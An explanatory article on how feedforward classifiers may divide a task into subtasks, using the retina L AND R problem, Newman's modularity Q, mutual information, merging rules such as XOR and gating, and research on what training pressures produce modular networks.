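# How feedforward classifiers divide a task into subtasks, and how to detect the division from their activity

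## What does it mean for a classifier to solve its task in parts?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs with and without a cat. One common kind is the feedforward neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. The last holds the output unit, whose value is the network's answer. The units in between are called hidden units. Signals pass from each layer to the next and never back.

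The value that a unit takes on a given input is its activity. Every connection has a number attached to it, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of the connection, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function f:

yⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ yᵢ + bⱼ)

If f is steep, the unit behaves much like a switch, off below some threshold and on above it.

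Training compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and changes the weights to reduce the errors. The labels specify only the final answer, not what any hidden unit should compute. In many tasks, the final answer depends on the answers to smaller questions, called subtasks. A network might solve such a task in parts, with one group of hidden units (a module) computing the answer to one subtask largely independently of the rest, a second module computing the answer to another, and the output unit combining the two. It might also classify every input correctly without dividing the task this way.

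### The retina task

A small pattern-recognition problem illustrates the difference. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used it in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* to study how modular networks evolve. It came from earlier work by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon. The network sees an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. Some patterns on each side count as objects, and the list is slightly different for each side. Let L stand for "there is an object on the left" and R for "there is an object on the right". The correct output is L AND R, which is yes if both halves contain an object and no otherwise.

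Each half has 16 possible patterns, 8 of which are objects, so the correct answer is yes for 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 full patterns (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019, *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*).

The task splits into subtasks because the four left pixels affect the answer only through L. Replacing one left object with another doesn't change the correct answer, whatever is on the right. A network can therefore reduce the sixteen possible left patterns to a single yes or no before combining the two sides. Ellefsen and colleagues also built a version without this property, in which they picked the 64 yes-patterns at random from the 256. In that version, each left pattern usually forms yes-patterns with a different set of right patterns, so no single yes-or-no question about the left half can replace its pixels.

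Solving one subtask alone does little to improve accuracy on the final label. A network that detects left objects perfectly but ignores the right half classifies 192 of the 256 patterns correctly, since it errs only on the 64 that have an object on the left and none on the right. A network that always answers no also gets 192 right.

Two hand-built networks, each with one hidden layer of on-off units, show how a classifier could solve the task with or without dividing it into parts.

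In the first network, 16 hidden units each recognise one object. Eight read only the left pixels and the other eight only the right. A unit gives weight +1 to every pixel that is on in its object and −1 to every pixel that is off. It switches on when the total exceeds the number of "on" pixels in its object minus one half, which happens only for an exact match. At most one left unit and one right unit can be active at a time, so the output unit adds up all sixteen activities and outputs yes if the sum is above 1.5. The eight left units are one module and the eight right units are another.

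The second network has 64 hidden units, built the same way, one for each full eight-pixel pattern that should get a yes. The output unit outputs yes if any of them is active. Every hidden unit takes input from both halves, and none indicates whether there is an object on the left. When the right half is empty, all 64 are inactive, so the hidden layer's activity doesn't show whether the left half contains an object.

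Both networks classify all 256 patterns correctly, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. Something similar holds for less artificial designs. Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost, using networks with three hidden layers of at most 8, 4 and 2 units, and found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range.

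A complete description of the first network's behaviour needs 36 table rows instead of 256: 16 for the left, 16 for the right and 4 for the AND. The division also helps predict the effects of changes. Lowering the output threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 is enough to turn L AND R into L OR R, while the second network would need 128 new hidden units. Clune and colleagues state that functional modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand, which is plausible, though they did not test it on anyone. The shorter description helps only if the network really has the division, and an investigator who assumed left and right modules in the second network would misdescribe how it works.

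### Wiring and function

Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish structural from functional modularity in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. It is functionally modular if different groups of units do different subtasks, and these groups need not match the densely connected ones. A functional module may even be a direction in activity, which is a fixed weighted combination of many units, with no units of its own. Béna and Goodman list four properties of modules, drawn from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account. A module carries out a sub-function of the overall function, it responds only to certain kinds of input, damage to it leaves the other modules working, and it has limited access to information outside itself. The left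 group in the 16-unit network has all four properties.

The usual measure of structural modularity is a number called Q. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why simply counting the connections between groups will not do. Put every node into one group and the count is zero, the lowest possible, though this "division" is worthless. What matters is whether there are fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. Let m be the total number of connections and let kᵢ, the degree of node i, be the number of connections that node i has. If connections fell at random, subject to those degrees, the expected number between nodes i and j would be kᵢkⱼ/2m. Let Aᵢⱼ be the actual number, usually 0 or 1, and let sᵢ be +1 if node i is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. Then

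Q = (1/4m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes, including each node with itself.

Suppose a network has six nodes that form two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, with a bridge between nodes 3 and 4. It has m = 7 connections. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3, and the others have degree 2. If each triangle is a group, the six connections inside the triangles each add 2 to the sum (once as i,j and once as j,i) and the bridge subtracts 2, for a total of 10. The chance term is the square of the difference between the groups' total degrees, divided by 2m. Both totals are 7, so this term is zero and Q = 10/28, or about 0.36. If the groups are instead {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}, two connections stay inside a group and five cross between groups. The degree totals are again equal, so Q = (4 − 10)/28, or about −0.21. With all six nodes in one group, Q is exactly 0. Removing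 the bridge and keeping each triangle as a group gives Q = 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

A network's Q normally means the highest Q of any division of its nodes, so finding it requires a search. Dividing the 16-unit retina network into a left side and a right side, with the output unit on the right, gives Q ≈ 0.40. This calculation counts the pixels, hidden units and output unit as nodes and ignores the direction of the connections.

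High Q does not imply functional modularity. If we replace the 16-unit network's weights with random numbers but keep its wiring, Q stays the same because it depends only on which connections exist. However, the two groups will almost certainly no longer compute anything useful.

The reverse implication also fails. If we restore the original weights and connect every left unit to the four right pixels, and every right unit to the four left pixels, with a weight of 0.1 each, the extra input to any unit is at most 0.4. That is too little to push a near miss over the threshold, so every hidden unit does exactly what it did before. Yet each hidden unit is now connected to every pixel and to the output, and no division of this wiring has a Q above zero. A measure that took the size of the weights into account would detect the difference in this case, but large weights can cancel each other out,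 and then a weighted count goes wrong too.

Trained networks show the same gap. Béna and Goodman trained pairs of recurrent 25-unit groups, each of which saw one handwritten digit, on a task that required each group to pass the other only one bit, whether its digit was odd or even. Because the networks were recurrent, the results bear on feedforward classifiers only indirectly. With a fraction p of the possible connections between the groups present, Q is (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), so a Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 of 625 possible connections in each direction. Even above that value the groups specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum. This is perhaps unsurprising, since 69 connections can carry far more than one bit. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) similarly reports that forcing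 the weights of deep networks into clusters reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles in the task.

*The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* reports on networks that evolved with a penalty on connections while their modularity was kept low. These networks solved significantly more sub-problems than networks that evolved for performance alone, although they were no more modular.

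The distinction between divided wiring and divided function is easy to lose in practice. One of the tests that Clune and colleagues use for functional modularity depends only on wiring, since it checks whether the best division of the network's connections puts the left and right inputs in different groups. Another test measures function by checking whether the network contains a pair of units whose outputs perfectly answer the left and right questions. When they evolved retina networks under a connection cost, 56 per cent of runs passed the first test and 39 per cent passed the second. Networks that failed the second test may still have had functional modules, since several units together may carry an answer that no single unit gives.

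### Measuring information in bits

We therefore cannot tell from the wiring alone whether a network has separate answers to L and R. Instead, we can record the activity of the hidden units over many inputs and use information theory to measure how much an observer could learn from it about each subtask.

The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

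A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits, which is lower because its result is easier to guess.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy remaining in X once Y is known. Suppose a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss and is wrong one time in four. Before the report, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. Whichever side the friend reports, the odds are three to one that it is correct, so about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. The report therefore gives about 0.19 bits of information about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

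Conditional mutual information is the mutual information of two variables that remains once a third is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

"Remains" can mislead, because conditioning can increase mutual information. If X and Y are separate tosses of a fair coin, they share no information. But once we know Z, whether the tosses match, each toss determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. Conditioning can also reduce mutual information. Two accurate reports of one fair coin toss share 1 bit, but they share none once the toss is known.

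We assume throughout that L and R are independent and that each is true half the time. Both assumptions hold exactly in the published version of the task if all patterns are equally frequent. Eight of the 16 patterns on each side are objects, so L and R are each true in half of the 256 cases, and they are independent because every left pattern occurs once with every right pattern. Clune and colleagues, and later Ellefsen and colleagues, presented each network with all 256 cases.

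Under these conditions the eight pixels carry 8 bits, 4 from each half, but the task needs only L and R, which carry one bit each (H(L) = H(R) = 1) and are independent (I(L;R) = 0). The correct output Y is yes a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits, the same as the biased coin's. Y is always no when L is false and equally likely to be yes or no when L is true. Knowing L therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y, so I(L;Y) ≈ 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. L gives more information about Y when R is known, with I(L;Y|R) = 0.5, because L determines Y in the half of cases where R is true and makes no difference in the other half.

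The idealisation soon fails outside such a complete and balanced set of patterns. A random sample of the 256 patterns will usually have some correlation between L and R by chance. In natural images the correlations are systematic. Béna and Goodman give the example that a horse is more likely than a car to have a green background. The answers to two subtasks then share information before any network has processed the image, so two groups of units can share information about them even if the groups aren't connected.

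## How can the answers to subtasks be combined at the output?

Suppose a retina network has a left module that outputs L = 1 when there is an object on the left and L = 0 otherwise, and a right module that outputs R in the same way for the right. The network must then combine L and R into a single answer. The rule it uses affects how many layers it needs and how much an observer can learn about each module from the final answer.

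### Thresholds on a weighted sum

The simplest rule needs only the output unit. The unit multiplies L by a weight w₁ and R by a weight w₂, adds the products, and outputs yes if the total is at least a threshold θ (the negative of its bias). With both weights set to 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives AND and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR.

| L | R | L + R | AND (θ = 1.5) | OR (θ = 0.5) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
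| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no |

AND and OR can therefore use the same two modules. To test how quickly networks adapt when only the merging rule changes, Clune and colleagues evolved networks until they performed perfectly on L AND R, then switched the correct output to L OR R. Networks that had evolved under a connection cost, which tend to be modular, adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks that had evolved for performance alone. When the switch was from L OR R to L AND R, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The connection cost also produced smaller networks, so part of the difference may come from having fewer weights to adjust.

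Negative weights allow other rules. Weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0.5 give "an object on the left but not on the right". A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs (Rojas, 1996, *Neural Networks*). The exceptions are XOR ("exclusive or"), which is yes when exactly one input is yes, and its negation, which is yes when both inputs are the same.

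### Why XOR needs another layer

As L + R rises from 0 to 2, the correct answer under XOR goes from no to yes and back to no, so no single threshold on this sum can work. Rojas proves that other weights don't help either. A threshold unit that computed XOR would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each combination of L and R:

- no object: 0 < θ
- left object only: w₁ ≥ θ
- right object only: w₂ ≥ θ
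- both objects: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last inequality.

Larger modules have the same problem. Suppose each module has any number of units, but each unit receives input only from its module's half of the retina, and the output unit adds up all their weighted activities. Let f₁ be the left module's total contribution to the sum for some left object, and f₀ its contribution for some left pattern that isn't an object. Let g₁ and g₀ be the same for the right. XOR requires f₁ + g₀ and f₀ + g₁ to be at least θ, so the four terms sum to at least 2θ. It also requires f₀ + g₀ and f₁ + g₁ to be below θ, so the same four terms sum to less than 2θ, a contradiction. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, used an argument of this form to show that a threshold unit can't detect whether a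 figure is all in one piece if each of its detectors receives input from only a small region.

One more layer solves the problem. In this layer, one unit computes L OR R and another computes L AND R, both taking input from the two modules. The output unit gives the OR unit a weight of 1 and the AND unit a weight of −1, with a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on when there is exactly one object. Because the OR and AND units belong to neither module, an investigator should expect some hidden units to respond to both halves in a network that solves an XOR task in parts.

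Dividing the task makes the extra layer necessary. A network can compute XOR without that layer if it has one hidden unit for each full pattern whose correct answer is yes, but this requires 128 hidden units.

### Adding evidence and choosing the largest output

Modules can also give graded answers. Minsky and Papert describe a threshold unit as weighing evidence from many simple detectors that examine the input independently. Each detector's weight reflects how far its result counts for or against a yes. The unit still compares a sum with a threshold, as it does for AND, but strong evidence from one detector can make up for weak evidence from another. This would cause errors in the retina network. If the left module's output could reach 2, a clear object on the left would pass the threshold of 1.5 with nothing on the right. Computing AND from a sum therefore requires modules with limited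 outputs.

A classifier with more than two classes usually has one output unit per class. Each unit adds up the evidence for its own class, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest total. If each class has a separate module, as in a digit classifier built from ten one-digit parts, combining them only requires picking the module with the largest output. This works only if the outputs are on a common scale. A module whose outputs are generally too high will have the largest output for some inputs from other classes, even if on its own it separates its class perfectly from the rest.

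Another option is to train a module for each pair of classes. *Deep and Modular Neural Networks* (Chen) describes a method that divides a task with M classes into M(M − 1)/2 such subtasks, or 45 for the ten digits. The method merges the results with three fixed operations: minimum, maximum and inversion. For instance, the minimum over a digit's nine comparisons is high only if every comparison favors that digit. Inversion turns the result of "3 against 5" into the result of "5 against 3", so one module can serve both digits.

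Chen also lists sums, products and majority votes among the fixed rules for combining networks. Many systems that use these rules are ensembles, whose members all answer the same question. If three networks each make an error on a different input, a majority vote corrects all three errors. A vote between L and R would make no sense, because they answer different questions.

### Gating

With gating, one part of the network controls how much another part's output counts. The best-known design is the mixture of experts, in which several expert networks receive the same input x and a gating network assigns them positive weights that add up to 1. In Chen's notation, the output is

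o(x) = Σₙ gₙ(x) oₙ(x), with gₙ(x) = exp(vₙ·x) / Σₖ exp(vₖ·x)

where oₙ(x) is the output of expert n and vₙ holds the gating network's weights for that expert. A stricter version, the associative switch, selects one expert for each input and ignores the others.

A mixture of experts usually divides the inputs among the experts. Sending each retina pattern to one expert would not separate L from R, because the task must be divided by question, and both the left and the right question have to be answered for every pattern.

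Gating fits better when the answer to one subtask determines what to do with the answer to another. XOR has this form. If there is no object on the left, the correct output is R, and if there is one, the correct output is NOT R. As a formula, this is

(1 − L)R + L(1 − R) = L + R − 2LR

No weighted sum of L and R contains the product LR, and the units described so far can't multiply their inputs. But when L and R are each 0 or 1, LR is the same as L AND R, which a threshold unit can compute. The network then needs the extra layer again for that unit.

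### What the final answer reveals about each subtask

Under AND, as calculated earlier, L alone shares about 0.31 bits with the output Y, and 0.5 bits once R is known. Most of the 0.31 bits come from the cases where Y is yes, because L must then be true, whereas L is still true in a third of the cases where Y is no. The figures for OR are the same, with yes and no exchanged.

Under XOR, the output Y is yes half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. L is equally likely to be true or false whatever the output, so I(L;Y) = 0. But if R is known, the output determines L, so I(L;Y|R) = 1 bit.

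| Merging rule | H(Y) | I(L;Y) | I(L;Y\|R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A module can thus answer its subtask perfectly and share no information with the final answer. Ranking hidden units by their mutual information with the output would put both modules of a perfect XOR network at the bottom, alongside units with random activity. Conditioning on R distinguishes the left module from a random unit, because the module then shares 1 bit with the output and the random unit still shares none. The same problem arises outside toy examples. Deciding whether two handwritten digits are both odd or both even, for instance, means computing the negated XOR of two odd-or-even answers.

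A gate can also affect the output without having any mutual information with it. Suppose a third subtask has a yes-or-no answer G, and the output Y is L when G is true and R when G is false. If all three answers are independent and balanced, Y is yes half the time whatever G is, so I(G;Y) = 0. But G still decides the output whenever L and R differ.

Under XOR, I(L;Y) is zero only if R is balanced. If three quarters of the inputs had an object on the right, the output would be the opposite of L in three quarters of cases, and I(L;Y) would be 0.19 bits. The left module would look more important, although it had not changed.

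### What training on the final label leaves undetermined

Negating both subtask answers does not change their XOR, because (NOT L) XOR (NOT R) = L XOR R. If the left module signals that there is no object on the left, and the right module signals that there is none on the right, the network still gets every label right. Training on the labels alone therefore does not favor either version.

Researchers have studied this problem in neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network identifies concepts in the input and a fixed logical program computes the label from them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as reaching a low training loss with the wrong concepts because some relabelling α of the concepts leaves the program's output unchanged. That is, β(α(c)) = β(c), where β(c) is the output for a combination of concepts c.

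The number of such relabellings depends on whether the network processes the concepts separately. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives a formula for networks that process them together. If n combinations of concepts lead to a label, the network can map each of them to any of the n without error, so that label has nⁿ mappings. For XOR of two bits, each label has two combinations, so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings get every label right. For XOR of three bits, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. But if a separate module handles each of two bits, only the correct mapping and the one that negates both bits remain. With three bits and the same mapping for each, only the correct one remains, since negating all three would flip the label.

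Some of the 16 mappings lose the subtask answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a family of mappings, one of which sends (0,0) and (1,1) to (0,0), and (0,1) and (1,0) to (1,0). The first "concept" is then the final answer, the second is always 0, and neither has any mutual information with L. Negation is much less of a problem for an investigator who uses information measures, because a unit that signals NOT L still carries one bit about L.

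If the merging rule is fixed as AND and each module sees only its own half, only the correct mapping gets every label right. But an ordinary classifier also learns its output unit's weights, so its modules may be negated under AND as well. For example, an output unit with weights of −1 and −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes L AND R from NOT L and NOT R.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that, in general, labels alone can't identify the correct concepts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) studied when logical constraints leave only one possible mapping. They prove that a one-to-one mapping can be unique only if swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another, but a counterexample shows that this condition isn't sufficient. Labelling some of the concepts directly can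 remove the remaining ambiguity. In a two-module XOR network, knowing whether there is an object on the left in a single input is enough to distinguish the correct mapping from the double negation.

### Splitting a trained classifier into single-class modules

If single-class outputs can be merged by choosing the largest, it may also be possible to divide a trained classifier into single-class modules. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) developed a method for this in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*. They wanted to build classifiers for any subset of the original classes without retraining.

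For each class, the method trains a mask that keeps only some of the network's connections, without changing the original weights. Every connection gets a score, and only those with the highest scores (the top 10 per cent in the main comparison) stay in the module. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the remaining connections distinguish the class from all others. A "grafting" layer after the network's last layer turns the original class outputs into a yes or no for the one class. Training also penalises differences between each module's scores and the average across all modules, so that the modules share connections and take up less space together. To combine the modules, the method runs each chosen module on the input and picks the class whose module outputs yes with the highest confidence.

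Kingetsu and colleagues applied this to networks with one to four hidden layers of 49 units each, trained on MNIST (images of ten handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of ten kinds of clothing). The table shows the accuracy of all ten modules together, next to that of the best of three variants of an earlier method by Pan and Rajan.

| Hidden layers | MNIST, new method | MNIST, earlier method | Fashion-MNIST, new method | Fashion-MNIST, earlier method |
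|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.47% | 94.91% | 84.63% | 85.85% |
| 2 | 95.92% | 96.83% | 85.44% | 87.58% |
| 3 | 96.61% | 96.33% | 86.30% | 87.10% |
| 4 | 96.75% | 96.79% | 86.42% | 87.95% |

The paper describes its method as more accurate than the earlier one in most cases, but the new method beats the best earlier variant in only two of these eight. It did save space, as intended. With one hidden layer, two MNIST modules together needed 12.2 per cent of the original connections, compared with 17.5 per cent without the penalty.

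Single MNIST modules averaged about 99 per cent accuracy, but a module that always output "no" would score about 90 per cent, because only about one image in ten shows a given digit. A balanced test, in which half the images show the digit being tested, is more informative. In the one-layer network with 10 per cent of connections kept, modules scored between 91.9 and 99.6 per cent on their own digit and between about 44 and 47 per cent on other digits. Such low scores are expected of good single-digit detectors. A perfect detector of 3s, tested as a detector of 5s, misses all the 5s and wrongly accepts the 3s, which make up about a ninth of the other half, so its accuracy is about 44 per cent.

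Other methods address problems with combining single-class modules. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) starts from the part of a trained image classifier responsible for one class. This part cannot give a negative answer, so the method adds a limited set of inputs from the other classes. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) trains the masks for all classes at once, using the recombined model's prediction. Errors in that prediction then adjust all the modules together, which should help put their outputs on a common scale.

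None of this establishes that the original classifiers were already solving their tasks in parts. The modules that Kingetsu and colleagues extracted overlap heavily, partly by design. Their average overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either module, was between 0.60 and 0.75. At 0.60, two modules of equal size share three quarters of their connections. Training a mask may also create a detector of 3s that the original network never used. As the paper notes, earlier researchers obtained accurate classifiers from networks with random weights just by choosing which connections to remove.

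## What makes a network separate its subtasks?

Training a network for accuracy does not by itself favor separate subtasks, because networks that mix them can be perfect too. The 64-unit retina network is one example, and most networks that separate L from R have close relatives that don't. Suppose two hidden units hold L and R, and the next layer multiplies their activities h by a weight matrix W. If we replace the activities by Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and the weights by WM⁻¹, the next layer receives the same input as before:

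(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

Unless M only rescales or swaps the two units, at least one of them now depends on both L and R. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) point out in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that there are many more such mixed solutions than separate ones. Training is therefore unlikely to end at a separate solution unless something besides the accuracy objective penalises mixing.

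### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether a penalty on connections is enough to make a network separate its subtasks. They evolved retina networks from random starting points, in populations of 1,000. In each generation the fitter networks left more offspring, and random mutations added connections, removed them, or changed weights and biases by one step on a short scale of whole numbers. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also penalized the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, with the hidden units placed to minimize this sum. To give accuracy priority, the algorithm considered the penalty in only about a quarter of its comparisons between networks. Every run lasted 25,000 generations, and the correct output was always L AND R.

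| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Two units that answer L and R perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |

The difference in accuracy probably explains only part of the gap in the last row. A network that contains perfect answers to both subtasks has little left to get wrong, and fewer of the networks evolved for accuracy alone were perfect. In a further batch, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the connection cost to collect 50 perfect networks, and 320 runs without it. At that rate, about 8 of the 50 networks evolved for accuracy alone would have been perfect, but none of the 50 had the two subtask units.

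Several control experiments support the idea that the connection cost caused the rise in modularity. Replacing the cost with a random number, so that selection still had two objectives, did not produce the same rise. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them produced neither modular networks nor networks with fewer connections.

The cost doesn't specify how many modules there should be or which units belong to them, but it does depend on the pixels' positions. The left pixels sit next to one another, so short connections might favor a left-right division for that reason alone. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the pixels' positions, the median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the result without shuffling. They also got similar results when they counted connections instead of measuring their length.

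Separate modules save connections because each unit needs input from only part of the retina. The saving can be large. Of the two hand-built networks, the one with 16 units has 80 connections and the one with 64 units has 576. Among the high-performing networks that Clune and colleagues found, those with the least wiring were highly modular.

However, part of the rise in Q is unrelated to subtasks. Among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, whatever their accuracy. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no left and right subtasks (deciding whether any four pixels were on), though Q stayed lower than on the retina task. On two other tasks built from separate XOR problems, networks evolved with a connection cost had a module for each problem in nearly every run, while networks evolved without it almost never did. A connection cost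 thus seems to make wiring more modular in general, and the modules match subtasks when the task has them.

### Goals that change

Kashtan and Alon (2005) had already evolved modular networks without a connection cost, by changing the goal during evolution. Each new goal combined the same subtasks differently, for example L AND R, then L OR R. Under a constant goal, evolution produced non-modular networks that were slower to adapt.

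Changing goals could have this effect because switching from AND to OR takes far fewer changes in a network with separate answers to L and R, as with the two hand-built retina networks. If the goal switches often, the lineages that recover fastest after each switch leave the most offspring.

The early evidence for this explanation came from simulations, which are hard to analyse mathematically. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, therefore built a model simple enough to solve with equations. The model suggests how modular structure can appear rapidly and why evolution was much faster in simulations with changing goals.

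The kind of mutation also matters. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) compares mutations that add a random amount to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply it by a random factor. When the goal was modular, multiplicative mutations led to modular structure and additive ones did not. This makes sense because multiplying a weak connection by a moderate factor leaves it weak, whereas adding random amounts keeps restoring connections that had nearly disappeared.

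Clune and colleagues compared the connection cost with changing goals. With a constant goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as goals that changed at the most effective rate. Goals that changed slowly produced less modularity than the connection cost. Combining the connection cost with changing goals gave the highest Q.

Training a network on changing goals does not require specifying the module boundaries, but whoever designs the goals must know the subtasks in advance. An ordinary training set gives each image one fixed label, so the goal does not change.

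### Which combinations of answers occur

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights in small steps and seldom removes a connection completely. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty that adds the sum of the squared weights to the error. In a linear network, weight decay does not favor separate units, because mixing L and R leaves this sum unchanged if the matrix M in the equation above is a rotation.

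Separate units can become cheaper when activity also has a cost and can't fall below zero. The second condition holds for the widely used ReLU unit, which outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when separation is cheapest in a simple case. Their network is a linear autoencoder, which encodes a list of variables s in hidden activities z and then reconstructs the variables from those activities. Among all networks that reconstruct s perfectly, they looked for the one that minimises

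⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²), with z = W_in s + b_in ≥ 0

The first term is the average squared activity. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights into and out of the hidden layer. The code is called modular if each hidden unit depends on at most one variable.

Two variables are enough to show how the answer depends on the data. Let s₁ and s₂ each range from −1 to 1, with an average of 0 and no correlation. A unit that carries only s₁ needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, so its activity is s₁ + 1. The same is true of a unit for s₂. A unit that mixes the two has activity s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is just large enough to prevent negative values. The average squared activities are

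- two separate units: Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) + 2
- one mixed unit: Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) + b²

Mixing therefore saves energy only if b² is less than 2. If s₁ and s₂ are sometimes both −1, b must be 2, and mixing uses more energy. If their sum never falls below −1, b = 1 is enough, and mixing uses less. Mixing and separating use equal energy when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

We can also see this in a plot of s₁ against s₂. The full range is a square, and a circle of radius 1 fits exactly inside it. If a corner is cut off, mixing becomes better than separating once the cut goes into the circle. Dorrell and colleagues prove a general version for any number of variables, in which correlations stretch the circle into an ellipse. Separate units are optimal if and only if the smallest convex shape around the data points encloses this ellipse.

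As a formula, the condition is that for every set of weights w that mixes at least two variables,

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

Here each variable has its average subtracted, and its sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. All minima are over the data points. The constant λ does not appear, so the result does not depend on how strongly the weights are penalized relative to the activity.

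Statistical independence of the variables is enough for separation, but it isn't necessary. Whether every combination of values occurs matters more than how much information the variables share. Suppose that L and R are each true half the time and agree with probability p. The condition then holds for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Even if L and R agree in 99 per cent of images, and so share about 0.92 bits, separate units are optimal because all four combinations still occur. If instead one combination never occurs and the other three are equally common, L and R share only about 0.25 bits, but the condition fails and the optimal code contains a unit that depends on both.

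Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the theory in simulations. In one dataset, removing a single data point changed the optimal code from modular to mixed. Across many generated datasets, the inequality correctly predicted which codes would be modular, while a measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not.

They also tested nonlinear feedforward networks, to which the proof does not apply. One network received an image with a single pixel switched on and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When region and position were independent, different hidden units represented them if the network had ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, but not without these constraints.

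The researchers then changed which pairs of region and position occurred in training. They measured separation by how far each unit specialised in one answer, using the conditional mutual information between the unit's activity and each answer, given the other answer. Removing pairs from the corners of the range caused much more mixing than adding a correlation that left the corners in place, even when both changes created the same amount of mutual information between the answers. Removing pairs along the diagonal did not cause mixing. Nonlinear autoencoders showed a similar pattern, including one trained on realistic images of objects.

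In this theory, training determines the number and size of the modules, but the variables must be specified in advance and the network must output all of them. In the pixel experiment, region and position were both training targets. A retina classifier outputs only L AND R, so it needn't preserve enough information to recover L and R separately, and the theory can't predict whether it will.

### Noise that grows with activity

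Random noise in the hidden units can also favor separate subtasks. Qian and colleagues trained feedforward networks with three hidden layers of 32 units each to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs, y₁ = f₁(x₁) to y₄ = f₄(x₄). This is a regression task, so the outputs are numbers instead of classes. During training they added noise to each hidden unit's activity h, with variance proportional to |h|ᵅ. With α = 0 the noise is additive and its variance doesn't depend on the activity. With α = 1 the variance is proportional to the size of the activity, as in the Poisson-like firing of some biological neurons, and with α = 2 the noise is multiplicative.

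To look for modules, the researchers grouped the units in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. A standard calculation on these similarities gives one value near 0 for each separate cluster, so a network with four independent streams should have four values near 0, then a jump to larger ones. They found this pattern when the noise was Poisson-like or multiplicative, but not when it was additive or absent. In these networks, separate streams of connections also mean separate functions, because an output connected to only one input can't depend on the others.

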